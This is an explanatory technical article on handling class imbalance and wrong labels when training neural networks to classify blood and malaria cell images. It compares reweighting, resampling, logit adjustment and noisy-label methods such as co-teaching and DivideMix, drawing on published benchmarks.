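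Oversampling encourages a network to memorise the images of the rare class. Balancing 20 images against 10,000 means repeating each rare image 500 times for every pass through the common class, so after 100 passes the network has trained on each one 50,000 times. It can reduce its loss by fitting accidental details, such as a speck of stain or the edge of a neighbouring cell. Flipping, rotating and recolouring the images makes the copies less alike but can't add a nucleus shape that is missing from all 20. Giving the same images large weights also encourages memorisation.

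Undersampling avoids the repetition but would discard 9,980 of the 10,000 common cells. The network also learns general features from those cells, such as the outline of a nucleus or the texture of cytoplasm, that help it recognise every class. Another option is to create artificial rare examples by interpolating between real ones, but Cui and colleagues warn that errors in the new examples can mislead the network.

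Milder schemes fall between natural and balanced sampling. Square-root sampling draws each class in proportion to the square root of its size, so the common class in the example appears 22 times as often as the rare one instead of 500 times. Progressively balanced sampling starts with natural class frequencies and gradually equalises them. *BAPE* (2025), a paper on classifying images with imbalanced classes, cites earlier findings that favour both schemes for ordinary training.

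### How reweighting distorts probabilities

Suppose that a fraction *q* of the cells with a certain appearance are blasts, and that the network gives all of them a probability *p* of being a blast. If blasts have weight *w*₁ and other cells *w*₀, the average loss for these cells is

$$-\,w_1\,q\log p \;-\; w_0\,(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to *p* to zero gives the prediction with the lowest loss:

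$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{w_1}{w_0}\times\frac{q}{1-q}$$

When a network is trained with class weights, its predicted odds are the true odds multiplied by the weight ratio. If 1% of cells are blasts, inverse-frequency weights have a ratio of 99:1. A cell with a true 1% chance of being a blast has odds of 1 to 99. The weights change these odds to 1 to 1, so the network outputs a probability of 50%. Oversampling blasts 99-fold has the same effect.

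The correction is to divide the odds by the weight ratio *r*:

$$q = \frac{p}{p + r(1-p)}$$

With *r* = 99, a reported probability of 90% becomes 8.3%. With more than two classes, the correction divides each probability by its class's weight and rescales the results to add up to one.

Balancing a dataset before training causes the same problem, even if the training itself is unweighted. Half the crops in the NIH malaria set show parasitised cells, whereas a patient whose parasite density is at the lower limit of clinical usefulness has about 50,000 uninfected cells for every parasite. If each type of cell looked the same in both settings, a 99% probability of infection that was calibrated on the balanced set would correspond to about 0.2% in that patient's blood.

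The equation also shows that an ideal unweighted network can make the same decisions as an ideal weighted one by using a different cut-off. A weight ratio of 99:1 with a cut-off of 50% is equivalent to no weighting with a cut-off of 1%. This is the midway cut-off from the earlier bell-curve example, which found more blasts but also raised many more false alarms.

Moving the threshold makes the trade-off between missed blasts and false alarms explicit. If missing a blast is *c* times as bad as raising a false alarm, the best cut-off for the predicted probability of a blast is 1/(1 + *c*). Inverse-frequency weights set *c* to 99 simply because 1% of cells are blasts. A laboratory may want a very different value, and with an unweighted network it can change *c* without retraining.

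Van den Goorbergh and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested oversampling, undersampling and adding artificial examples with logistic regression, a simple statistical model, in simulations and on data for diagnosing ovarian cancer. All three methods made the models strongly overestimate the probability of the rare outcome, and none made them better at ranking patients by risk. The methods improved the balance between sensitivity and specificity, but moving the threshold did so about as well.

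These results don't transfer directly to deep networks, because logistic regression doesn't learn features. In a deep network, reweighting can also change which features the network learns and, as Zhao and Thrampoulidis found, how soon it learns them. The probability correction is also less exact. It assumes that the network minimises the average loss over all possible cells, but a network that has memorised its training images is overconfident for reasons other than the reweighting. A team should therefore check the corrected probabilities on unweighted validation data.

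### Logit adjustment and balanced softmax

Logit adjustment extends threshold moving to many classes. A logit is another name for the raw score *z*. By Bayes' rule, dividing the predicted probability of a class by its frequency π leaves a quantity proportional to *P(x | y)*. In terms of scores, the classifier picks the class with the largest value of

$$z_k - \log \pi_k$$

Logit adjustment subtracts the log of each class's frequency from that class's score. With 10,000 images of one class and 20 of another, the rare class's score rises by log 500, or about 6.2, relative to the common one's. *Class Confidence Aware Reweighting for Long Tailed Learning* (2026) notes that, in theory, this rule minimises the balanced error, the average of the classes' error rates. Applying it after training takes almost no computation and leaves the original probabilities available.

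Balanced softmax makes the same adjustment during training. It adds log π to each score when computing the loss and omits it when classifying new cells. Because this term already accounts for class frequency, the network can lower its loss only by learning what the cells look like. The unadjusted scores give probabilities that assume all classes are equally common, so they need correcting for use at natural frequencies.

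Both methods move the boundary between two classes by the same amount for every image. *Beyond Logit Adjustment* (2026) gives the example of a classifier trained on far more cats than leopards. It assigns one picture of a cat 67% for "cat" and 33% for "leopard", so any correction that favours leopards by more than a factor of two makes that answer wrong. But a correction that small can't fix the errors on leopard images that received a much lower leopard score. The paper's method learns additional corrections for pairs of competing classes. A blood classifier could have the same problem with band and segmented neutrophils, since an offset large enough to correct the label on bands with low scores would also relabel many segmented cells as bands.

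The offset also depends on knowing the right class frequencies, and *Prior2Posterior* argued that these may not match the training counts. If a team already uses class weights or balanced sampling, adding the full offset would correct for the same imbalance twice.

### Why weights can stop working

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that class weights can lose their effect during long training. They trained a convolutional network on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs, with weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights changed the predictions strongly at first, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to the share of test images classified as dogs. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed about a given test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random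 starting point.

The explanation begins with a network that already classifies every training image correctly. For an image with a large margin *m*, the cross-entropy loss is approximately *e*⁻ᵐ. Multiplying it by a weight *w* gives

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\log w)}$$

A weight of 99 has the same effect as requiring about 4.6 more units of margin. That matters when typical margins are 2 or 3. But the network can keep reducing its loss by scaling up all its scores, and once margins reach several hundred, 4.6 makes almost no difference. In simple linear networks, the boundary ends up as far as possible from the nearest training images on both sides. Its position depends on where those images lie, so weighting or copying them doesn't move it. Undersampling can move it, because it may remove some of the nearest images.

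Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) formally explained the effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) points out that earlier work had shown the failure only for losses that shrink exponentially with the margin, such as cross-entropy. If a loss instead shrinks as a power of the margin, a weight multiplies the required margin by a constant, and scaling up the scores doesn't cancel this. The paper warns that losses that add a class-dependent amount to the scores, such as balanced softmax and LDAM, also become ineffective in very long training without regularisation (a penalty or other restraint on overfitting).

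The network's default solution works poorly for rare classes. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) studied a linear classifier with enough parameters to fit all its training data. In this model, random variation among the common-class examples dominates the weights that should identify a rare class, so the classifier often mislabels new rare-class examples.

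It is less clear whether ordinary training goes on long enough for this to happen. Zhao and Thrampoulidis object that the weight-independent solution appears only very late, since even linear models approach it exponentially slowly. Mathematicians have also proved that training reaches that solution only in limited cases. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, L2 regularisation, which penalises large network weights, restored some of the effect of class weights. So did batch normalisation, which rescales the values passed between layers, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not.

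Most convolutional networks for blood cells include batch normalisation, so class weights probably keep part of their effect. How much they keep is hard to predict because it depends on the strength of the regularisation and the length of training. Byrd and Lipton complain that practitioners must then adjust a seemingly unrelated setting to get the class weighting they wanted. Because the weights may have only part of their intended effect, dividing the odds by the full weight ratio can overcorrect the probabilities.

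### Retraining only the last layer

Two-stage training separates learning features from deciding between classes. In the first stage, the whole network trains on the natural mix of images, which makes full use of the common cells. The second stage freezes every layer except the last and retrains that layer on balanced classes. Because only this small layer trains on the heavily repeated images of rare cells, the network has less capacity to memorise them.

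Retraining focuses on the last layer because this layer often develops larger weights for common classes, which raises their scores. Retraining can remove this bias, but it can't separate two cell types that the frozen features don't distinguish. The retrained layer can also still overfit if a class has only a dozen or so examples.

Le and colleagues used this method for their WBCBench entry. They trained each network for up to 100 passes with ordinary cross-entropy, then replaced the last layer and trained the new one for up to 50. In the second stage, they sampled all classes equally often and used effective-number weights (β = 0.9999) and a partial focal loss. On their own held-out images, macro-F1 rose from 65.8% to 70.4% for ResNet-50 and from 68.7% to 70.6% for ResNet-152. It fell from 71.2% to 66.0% for the Swin transformer, which lost much of its precision.

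Correcting twice for class frequency may have contributed to that drop. Equal sampling already removes that imbalance. At the competition's training counts, the effective-number weights then weight each prolymphocyte several hundred times as heavily as a segmented neutrophil. But the two ResNets were corrected the same way and lost much less precision, so double correction can't be the whole explanation.

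### Comparing the methods on blood and kidney cells

*MONICA*, a benchmark released in October 2024, compared more than 30 methods on 12 medical image sets. In one of these, BloodMNIST, the researchers removed training images until the largest class had 100 times as many as the smallest. That left 4,809 training images, which works out at about 2,330 in the largest class and 23 in the smallest. They left the test set unchanged. Another set, TissueMNIST, shows kidney cells in eight classes and also had a 100:1 imbalance. All the methods in the table below used a ResNet-50.

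For both sets, the researchers divided the classes into three groups: three common, two intermediate and three rare classes. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the common and rare classes. The average is the mean of the three groups' accuracies, including the intermediate group's, so it differs from the share of all cells classified correctly.

| Method | Blood, common | Blood, rare | Blood, average | Kidney, common | Kidney, rare | Kidney, average |
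|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 97.3 | 82.0 | 92.1 | 64.4 | 23.2 | 49.9 |
| Resampling | 95.8 | 91.2 | 95.4 | 50.3 | 52.9 | 56.0 |
| Reweighting | 97.4 | 88.1 | 94.9 | 59.7 | 43.4 | 56.4 |
| Effective-number weights | 96.9 | 85.8 | 93.7 | 60.4 | 43.7 | 57.2 |
| Focal loss | 97.1 | 80.8 | 92.4 | 61.9 | 22.1 | 49.0 |
| LDAM | 96.7 | 87.3 | 94.2 | 63.3 | 14.6 | 47.5 |
| Balanced softmax | 96.6 | 90.7 | 95.1 | 53.9 | 52.9 | 58.4 |
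| Logit adjustment after training | 96.7 | 90.3 | 94.9 | 59.0 | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| Retrained last layer | 97.6 | 87.4 | 94.8 | 59.5 | 38.7 | 55.3 |
| GCL, both stages | 96.4 | 95.6 | 97.2 | 48.3 | 46.9 | 54.6 |

On blood cells, resampling cut the error rate for rare classes from 18% to 9% but raised it by 1.5 percentage points for common ones. Focal loss didn't help, as expected from the calculation above. The best method, GCL, adds random variation to the scores during training, with more for rare classes, and then retrains the last layer with rebalanced sampling. It also blends pairs of training images and their labels, a technique called MixUp. MixUp alone reached only 79.9% on rare blood cells, but removing it from GCL lowered the average on a set of skin images from 64.1% to 62.0%.

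The trade-offs are much larger on the kidney cells, which are harder to classify. Resampling more than doubled accuracy on rare classes but lowered it by 14 points on common ones. LDAM did worse than plain training on rare classes. Logit adjustment had the highest average of the methods in the table and only changes the scores of a trained network, so it is sensible to try it before any method that requires retraining.

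Small differences in these figures mean little, because MONICA reports no error bars. Some entries also look wrong. A version of logit adjustment applied during training reached only 51.4% on rare blood cells, while a loss with what should be essentially the same formula reached 91.9%. The weaker version also scored below plain training on rare kidney cells, as would happen if its offset had the wrong sign. The appendix repeats the blood-cell results under the heading of a CT dataset.

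Byrd and Lipton found that longer training weakens the effect of class weights, and MONICA's results on skin images, which aren't microscopy, fit this. After 50 passes through the training data, reweighting had raised accuracy on rare classes by 15 points over plain training and lowered it on common classes by 11. After 200 passes, the gain had shrunk to 6 points but not vanished, and the loss on common classes had disappeared. The test was small, with only 300 test images for the rare classes.

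Pretraining made a bigger difference than any of these corrections. On the same skin images, plain training averaged 59.3% starting from ImageNet weights and 31.6% starting from random ones. No correction raised the pretrained network's average by more than about 5 points. Without pretraining, plain training almost never recognised the rare classes (0.3%), whereas resampling reached 56.0%. Gains published for networks trained from scratch may therefore overstate what a team using a pretrained network can expect.

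Many newer comparisons share that limitation and use everyday photographs. *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* (2026) compared its own weighting scheme with seven others and plain cross-entropy on CIFAR-100, using a small ResNet. The new scheme beat cross-entropy by 6.3 to 7.1 points, depending on the degree of imbalance. The closest recent test on blood cells is Nguyen and colleagues' WBCBench entry, in which adding other standard remedies to class weights brought no improvement.

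## Where wrong labels come from and what they do to training

Class weights and oversampling increase the influence of every image labelled as a rare class, including images with the wrong label. In a rare class, wrong labels can outnumber right ones even when nearly all the labels in a dataset are correct. Suppose a reader labels 10,000 white cells, of which 100 are truly blasts, and misses 5% of the blasts and mistakes 2% of the other cells for blasts. The set then has 95 correct "blast" labels and 198 wrong ones, so only 32% of the "blast" labels are correct, although about 98% of all labels are.

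The share of "blast" labels that are correct depends mainly on how often the reader mistakes other cells for blasts. If the reader missed no blasts, that share would rise only to 34%. Reducing the proportion of other cells mistaken for blasts from 2% to 0.1% would raise it to 91%.

### Agreement falls as classes become finer

Trained readers usually, but not always, agree on whether a slide contains malaria parasites. *Comprehensive competency assessment of malaria microscopists and laboratory diagnostic service capacity* (2020) describes a test of 237 microscopists in Ethiopia. They missed the parasites in 318 of 1,896 readings of positive slides (16.8%) and reported parasites in 47 of 474 readings of negative slides (9.9%). Overall, they matched the expert result 84.6% of the time.

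Some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if both sides gave each answer as often as they did, but at random. In the Ethiopian test, 80% of the readings were of positive slides and the microscopists answered "positive" 69% of the time, so chance would produce 61% agreement. Kappa is therefore 0.60, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

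Microscopists disagree more on harder questions. In *Quality assessment of malaria microscopic diagnosis*, microscopists at a hospital in Senegal all agreed on the eight slides they had to classify as positive or negative. Fewer than half agreed on the parasite count for four of the six counting slides, and they reached no agreement on a slide of *Plasmodium ovale*, one of the less common species.

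The parasite's life stage is even harder to label, because the parasite grows continuously from a small ring into a larger form that divides. In *Automated detection and staging of malaria parasites from cytological smears*, all annotators agreed on whether a cell was infected for 99% of the test cells, but they all agreed on the stage for only 60% of the parasites in the training set. Agreement on infected cells could also be much lower than 99%, because only about 6% of the cells in the whole collection were infected. Disputes over 1% of cells could therefore involve as many as one infected cell in six.

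Abbas and Dijkstra (2020), in *Detection and stage classification of Plasmodium falciparum*, divided the parasite's cycle into seven stages and had a single expert label each image. When a second expert relabelled a sample of 115 parasites, the two experts agreed on 38%. The sample contained similar numbers of each stage and was apparently harder than the full set. A program trained on the original labels matched the first expert's labels on 51% of the sample and the second's on 29%, which suggests that it had learned some of the first expert's labelling habits.

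White blood cells show the same pattern. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI in leukocyte classification*, asked 15 morphologists from five Chinese hospitals to classify 19,174 cells that three senior experts had already labelled. Measured against those reference labels, the morphologists' accuracy ranged from 84.8% to 97.6%, and all of them exceeded 90% on normal cell types. But the 15 morphologists and the AI analyser under test were not unanimous on any of the 75 promyelocytes, an early stage of neutrophil development.

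A promyelocyte matures gradually into a myelocyte, and its granules often hide the changes in the nucleus. Nine morphologists called one borderline cell a myelocyte, and six called it a promyelocyte. Morphologists tended to choose the later stage for such cells, while the analyser tended to choose the earlier one. A dataset that mixes labels from both sources would therefore contain two boundaries between the same classes.

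The three senior experts reached a kappa of 0.98, but the procedure made agreement more likely. They settled borderline cases using patients' clinical information, which a network given only the crop does not have. The researchers also excluded cases where all three experts gave different labels, which they attributed to faulty images.

Experts also disagree with their own earlier labels. In *CW-NET for multitype cell detection and classification in bone marrow examination*, two examiners labelled 665 marrow cells twice, a week apart. The agreement between each examiner's two sets of labels (kappa) was 0.61 and 0.79, no higher than the 0.80 between the two examiners on another sample. Annotators can disagree even about simple features of healthy cells. For *WBCAtt+* (2026), new annotators relabelled 1,000 white-cell images from the Barcelona collection and matched the original description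 of cell size only 79% of the time.

In cytology, the examination of loose cells instead of intact tissue, experts can disagree about which cells to label at all. In *CytoCrowd* (Si, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), four pathologists marked cells of interest in 446 images. Of the cells marked by at least one pathologist, only 11% were marked by all four, and 35% were marked by just one. These figures measure agreement on which cells to mark, not on which class they belong to. A detector trained on one pathologist's marks would learn to treat as background many cells that another pathologist would have marked.

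### Labels that nobody gave to the individual cell

Some labels are wrong because nobody judged each cell. A genetic test, for example, gives one result per patient, and researchers may copy that result onto every cell. Zamora, Zuniga and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Vision Foundation Models for Robust Leukemia Cell Classification*, note that some blood-smear collections have labels for patients but not for single cells. If researchers give each cell its patient's diagnosis, they also label normal cells from a person with acute myeloid leukaemia as "leukaemia".

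Jain, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Genetic Mutations from Single-Cell Bone Marrow Images in Acute Myeloid Leukemia*, tried to filter out the normal cells first. They trained a network on more than 170,000 expert-labelled marrow cells to separate blasts from other cells, and it reached about 90% accuracy. They then applied it to a second collection of 189 smears from leukaemia patients and healthy donors. They describe these smears as peripheral blood, although the paper's title refers to bone marrow. Two haematopathologists checked the network's predictions and found about 20% of them wrong.

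Each cell that the network had classified as a blast then received the mutation label of its slide. A second network learned from these cells to distinguish four genetic types of leukaemia, and reached 85% accuracy after a majority vote among the cells. The team used a training loss that assumed 20% of the labels were wrong.

That 20% is how often the first network confused blasts with other cells, not a measured error rate for the mutation labels. The share of normal cells among the predicted blasts could be higher or lower. Jain and colleagues also report no comparison with an ordinary loss, so the 85% doesn't show that their adjustment helped.

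Copying a slide's label to all its cells creates another risk, because those cells also share a stain and a background colour. A network can lower its training loss by recognising the slide, without learning anything about the mutation. Jain and colleagues do not state whether they kept each slide's cells together when they split the data, so some of the 85% may reflect this shortcut.

Software produces wrong labels too. For *Automated detection and staging of malaria parasites*, a network proposed outlines and labels, annotators corrected them, and the next network trained on the corrected versions. This saved time, but only one annotator corrected each image in the first stage, so any mistake that annotator overlooked became training data for the network that made the next suggestions. Automatic matching can also fail. In the study of dead cancer cells, software could not match some of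 the experts' marks to a nucleus.

Finally, some images don't show enough for anyone to decide. The malaria annotators chose "unsure" for 9% of their labels, and without that option they would have had to guess. In WBCBench, Tian and colleagues blurred and recoloured images but kept the experts' labels. Such a label can be correct even if the feature that justified it is no longer visible. It then affects training much as a wrong label does, because images that look the same have different labels.

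### Suspect labels in two public datasets

Fuhad and colleagues found labelling errors in the NIH malaria set while studying the images for another purpose. Some cells labelled "parasitised" seemed to contain no parasite, and some labelled "uninfected" seemed to contain one. An expert confirmed that some of the labels were wrong. The team then relabelled the images, setting aside 647 "parasitised" ones (4.7% of that class) as wrong or suspicious and 750 "uninfected" ones (5.4%) as suspicious. This reduced the total from 27,558 to 26,161.

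These percentages are not error rates. The team did not report how many of the images were definitely mislabelled, and errors that didn't look odd to them may remain.

Researchers still use the NIH set, but it is often unclear which labels they use. Ahamed, Nahiduzzaman and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Malaria diagnosis through interpretable customized CNNs architectures*, list more than a dozen studies of the set but don't say whether each used the original or the corrected labels. *Semantic Explanation for Malaria Diagnosis* (2026) describes a source collection of 27,558 images, which matches the uncorrected total, but calls it by the name of a different malaria collection.

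The distinction matters because several of the listed studies report accuracies above 99%. If all 1,397 suspect labels were wrong, a classifier that identified every cell correctly would match only 94.9% of the original labels. A score above 99% on the full original set would therefore mean either that the network had learned to repeat the annotator's mistakes or that most of the suspect labels were right.

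Gitau and colleagues had haematologists check the WBCBench labels more systematically. The 975 label errors the haematologists found amount to 2.5% of the training and validation data, and all were on images where the network and the label disagreed. They also reviewed 1,954 training images where the network and the label agreed, and judged 8.0% of these labels wrong. The share was 25.5% for plasma cells and 21.7% for lymphocytes. The sample deliberately covered all classes, so 8.0% is not an estimate for the whole dataset. Gitau and colleagues do not say whether the reviewers knew the network's prediction, which could have influenced their judgement.

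### Random errors and predictable errors

A transition matrix describes label noise by giving the probability of each recorded label for each true class:

$$T_{ij} = P(\text{recorded label } j \mid \text{true class } i)$$

The following values are invented.

| True class | Recorded as segmented neutrophil | Recorded as band neutrophil | Recorded as basophil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmented neutrophil | 97% | 3% | 0% |
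| Band neutrophil | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| Basophil | 1% | 0% | 99% |

This label noise is class-dependent because the error rate depends on the true class, and some wrong labels are more likely than others. Symmetric label noise has the same error rate for every class and spreads the errors evenly over the other classes. With three classes and a 10% error rate, 90% of the images in each class would be labeled correctly, and 5% would be given each of the two wrong labels. Researchers often test training methods by adding symmetric errors to clean data because these errors are easy to simulate.

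In the Ethiopian test, a real two-class example, the error rate was higher for positive slides (16.8%) than for negative ones (9.9%). Gitau and colleagues found that the WBCBench errors were also strongly asymmetric. When their network changed "lymphocyte" to "blast" or "segmented neutrophil" to "band neutrophil", the reviewers often agreed with it. When it made the opposite change, it was usually wrong. Rare cells were therefore often labeled as common ones, which removes examples from a rare class without adding many wrong ones.

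In image-dependent label noise, the probability of an error also varies between images of the same class. A neutrophil with clearly separate lobes is almost never mislabelled, while one whose nucleus has just begun to narrow might get either label. Each image then has its own transition matrix. Expert errors are mostly of this kind because experts rarely mislabel a typical cell. They disagree mostly about cells at the boundaries between stages and cells with hidden or ambiguous features.

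In *Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification*, Hekler, Kather and colleagues (2020) used 804 close-up photographs, rather than microscopy images, of moles and melanomas with known biopsy results. About 21 dermatologists judged each image on average, and their majority decision was wrong for 277 images (34%). The error rate was high partly because every lesion had been suspicious enough to biopsy.

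Hekler and colleagues trained the same type of network on each set of labels and tested it on 384 of the images by cross-validation. The network trained on biopsy labels matched the biopsy result 73.8% of the time, while the one trained on the dermatologists' labels matched it 64.2% of the time, about as often as the dermatologists themselves (65.1%).

The network trained on the dermatologists' labels matched their decisions on new images 75.0% of the time. If their mistakes had depended only on the true diagnosis, a network given every true diagnosis could have matched their decisions at most 65.1% of the time. The network must therefore have learned some of the mistakes, which were partly predictable from the image.

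More images with the same kind of label would not remove such errors, because a better network would reproduce the experts' labels more closely. A majority vote does not remove errors that most readers share, but it works better against individual mistakes. In CytoCrowd, the majority label matched the senior pathologist's for 90% of the cells located correctly, although the senior pathologist had reviewed the same annotations before setting the reference labels.

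### How a network learns wrong labels

Large networks can fit even random labels, but they usually learn patterns shared by many images first and memorise individual labels later. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 typical lymphocytes, 50 of which are mislabelled "blast" at random. At the start, the network gives each cell a 50% probability of being a blast, so its error on every label is 0.5. The errors on the 950 correct labels push that probability down by a total of 475, while those on the 50 wrong labels push it up by 25. The network therefore learns that such cells are lymphocytes.

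The two forces balance once the predicted probability of "blast" reaches 5%, since 950 × 0.05 and 50 × 0.95 both equal 47.5. Each wrongly labelled cell then pushes 19 times as hard as a correctly labelled one. The network can reduce its loss further only by separating the 50 wrongly labelled cells from the others. Their cell type doesn't distinguish them, so the network must use accidental details such as a speck of stain.

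If a network fits a lymphocyte mislabelled as a blast by memorising a speck in the image, it may classify a new lymphocyte with a similar speck as a blast. Accuracy on correctly labelled test images can therefore rise, peak and fall, while accuracy on the training set keeps climbing towards 100%. How far test accuracy falls depends on the share of wrong labels, the length of training and the network's capacity to fit individual images.

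The network can learn predictable errors before this late stage because they form a pattern shared by many images. For example, readers may regularly call a certain kind of lymphocyte a blast. Validation images labelled by the same readers won't reveal the problem, because the network's mistakes will match their labels.

Class weights make both kinds of error more harmful. In the example with 293 "blast" labels and 9,707 others, inverse-frequency weights count each "blast" label 33 times as heavily as any other. If the 198 mistakes are random, 2% of ordinary-looking cells are labeled "blast". The weights raise the probability of "blast" that an ideal network predicts for any ordinary-looking cell from 2% to 40%, so a small further error is enough to make it classify one as a blast.

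The result is worse if all 198 mistakes fall on a group of 400 lymphocytes that resemble blasts. About half of that group then has the label "blast", and the weights raise the predicted probability from 50% to 97%. The network would call all 400 of them blasts, twice as many false alarms as the reader made.

Stopping training early limits how many random label errors a network memorises, but networks also learn correctly labelled rare examples late, as the experiment on handwritten digits showed. Stopping early can therefore leave a rare class only partly learned, and a method that discards late-learned images as mislabelled may remove correctly labelled blasts along with the errors.

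## Training methods for wrong labels, and why they discard rare classes

When a trained network confidently predicts a different class from the label, the label is often wrong, and most methods for training with noisy labels use this. These methods can work well for common classes, but a network trained on few promyelocytes also predicts other classes for correctly labelled ones, so the methods tend to discard or relabel the rare images that a team most needs to keep. Class weights then increase the influence of the wrong labels that remain. Mismatches between prediction and label are more useful for deciding which labels an expert should check.

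### Correcting the loss for known error rates

If a team knows the transition matrix *T*, the probability of each recorded label for each true class, it can build the errors into the loss. The network predicts a probability *p* for each true class, and the matrix converts these into probabilities for the recorded labels:

$$\tilde p_j = \sum_i p_i\,T_{ij}$$

Training then compares the converted probabilities with the recorded label. In the invented matrix of the previous section, readers recorded 30% of band neutrophils as segmented and 97% of segmented neutrophils correctly. Suppose the network gives a cell an 80% probability of being a band neutrophil and 20% of being segmented. The chance that a reader recorded it as "segmented" is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.97, or 43%. If the recorded label is "segmented", the loss is 0.83, compared with 1.61 without the conversion, so training penalizes the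 network less for a prediction based on the cell's appearance.

The matrix is hard to estimate. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) proves for a related two-class method that learning from wrong labels can approach the best classifier as fast as learning from correct ones, but only if the error rates are accurate. In *Co-teaching*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) tested a correction that estimates the matrix from an ordinary network's predictions. On handwritten digits with 20% random label errors, the correction raised accuracy from 94.1% to 98.8%. When 45% of each digit's labels were changed to one particular other digit, it lowered accuracy from 56.5% to 0.2%. Guessing would score 10%, so the estimated matrix probably had the true digits and the wrong labels swapped.

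Label error rates are harder to estimate for rare classes. WBCBench has 14 training images labelled as prolymphocytes, so one mistake changes the estimated rate by 7 percentage points. A single matrix of error rates also can't represent errors that depend on the image, such as those on neutrophils whose nuclei have just begun to narrow.

### Losses that reduce the effect of a wrong label

Symmetric cross-entropy adds a second term to the usual loss, with the roles of prediction and label reversed:

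$$L_{\text{reverse}} = -\sum_k p_k \log y_k$$

Because *y* is 0 for every class except the recorded one, and log 0 is infinite, programs replace log 0 with a fixed number such as −4. The reverse term then equals 4(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the recorded class. It raises that class's score in proportion to 4*p*(1 − *p*), compared with 1 − *p* for ordinary cross-entropy. At *p* = 0.5 the reverse term has twice the effect of the ordinary one, but at *p* = 0.01 its effect is only 0.04, against 0.99.

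The reverse term therefore gives more influence to images with uncertain predictions and almost none to labels to which the network assigns very low probability. But the loss still includes the ordinary term, so a wrong label affects the network's weights about as much as before, and the network can still fit it during long training.

Label smoothing changes the training targets. With 13 classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the recorded class gets a target of about 0.91 and each other class gets 0.008. Pushing the network's scores to extremes then no longer lowers the loss. Gitau and colleagues used this setting in their WBCBench entry. Smoothing treats all mistakes as equally likely, although slide readers confuse band neutrophils with segmented ones far more often than with basophils.

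### Selecting images by their loss

Co-teaching leaves suspect images out. Because networks memorise individual wrong labels late, a low loss early in training suggests a correct label. Han and colleagues train two networks from different random starting points, and repeat three steps for each batch:

1. Each network computes its loss on every image.
2. Each network selects the images with the lowest losses.
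3. Each network updates its weights using the images that the other one selected.

The exchange prevents a network from reinforcing its own mistakes. If it trained on its own selection, a wrong label that slipped through would have a lower loss next time and get through again. The share of images kept after *t* passes through the data is

$$R(t) = 1 - \tau\,\min(t/10,\,1)$$

Here *τ* is the share of wrong labels, which the team must know or estimate. With 20% wrong labels and batches of 128, the networks train on nearly the whole batch at first and on about 102 images per batch from the tenth pass onwards. On handwritten digits with half the labels replaced at random, co-teaching raised accuracy from 66.1% to 91.3%.

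Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, keep the suspect images but discard their labels. After a warm-up on all the data, the method fits two bell curves to the losses and computes *w*, the probability that an image belongs to the low-loss group. If *w* is at least 0.5, the image stays in the labelled set, with the target

$$\bar y = w\,y + (1-w)\,p$$

For example, if *w* is 0.8 and the network gives the recorded class a probability of 30%, the target for that class is 0.86. The other images get the average prediction of two networks as their new label. As in co-teaching, each network trains on the other's division of the images.

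Two parts of DivideMix are poorly suited to blood cells. The first is its warm-up, which works for random errors. When the wrong label is always a similar class, the network learns the wrong labels quickly and almost all losses approach zero. DivideMix adds a penalty on confident predictions to counter this. The second is a loss term that pushes the average prediction towards equal shares for all classes. In WBCBench, that would mean 7.7% for each cell type, although about half the cells are segmented neutrophils and only about one in 2,400 training images shows a prolymphocyte.

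DISC sets a separate confidence threshold for each image and updates it during training. It also compares the predictions for two altered versions of each image. It then trains on three groups: images with apparently correct labels, hard images, and images whose labels it has replaced.

### Results on blood cells

In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (December 2025), Ma, Hou and colleagues compared ten methods with plain cross-entropy training on seven medical datasets. Their benchmark, LNMBench, covers two synthetic patterns of label noise, symmetric errors and image-dependent errors, as well as the errors already present in real datasets. To make the image-dependent errors, the researchers trained a network on the correctly labelled test images, then gave training images wrong labels according to the probabilities this network assigned to the other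 classes.

The table gives percentage accuracy on BloodMNIST with image-dependent label errors. An epoch is one full pass through the training data, and the best epoch is the one after which the network scored highest on the test set. A team without correct test labels could not identify the best epoch. The average over the last five epochs shows the accuracy if training continues instead of stopping at the best epoch.

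| Method | 20% wrong labels, last five epochs | 50% wrong labels, best epoch | 50% wrong labels, last five epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 93.3 | 75.2 | 63.8 |
| T-Revision (transition matrix) | 93.1 | 79.8 | 57.1 |
| VolMinNet (transition matrix) | 91.3 | 72.7 | 61.5 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 89.6 | 86.8 | 51.0 |
| CDR (restricts some weight updates) | 96.0 | 76.4 | 65.4 |
| Co-teaching | 95.8 | 89.3 | 86.2 |
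| CoDis (variant of co-teaching) | 95.3 | 91.8 | 87.3 |
| DivideMix | 97.6 | 85.0 | 81.2 |

With 20% of labels wrong, plain training still performs well, though DISC did best, with 98.6%. At 50%, plain training lost more than 11 points between its best epoch and its last, while co-teaching lost only 3. Symmetric cross-entropy fell by 36 points and ended below plain training, which suggests that it delays memorisation but doesn't prevent it.

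Co-teaching would keep its advantage over plain training even with early stopping. When Ma and colleagues chose the epoch by accuracy on a validation set that also had wrong labels, co-teaching scored 88.7% and plain training scored 75.2%.

With 90% of labels wrong, every method failed, and none exceeded 22% on BloodMNIST even at its best epoch. At that level, the patterns that many images share are themselves wrong, and the network learns those patterns first.

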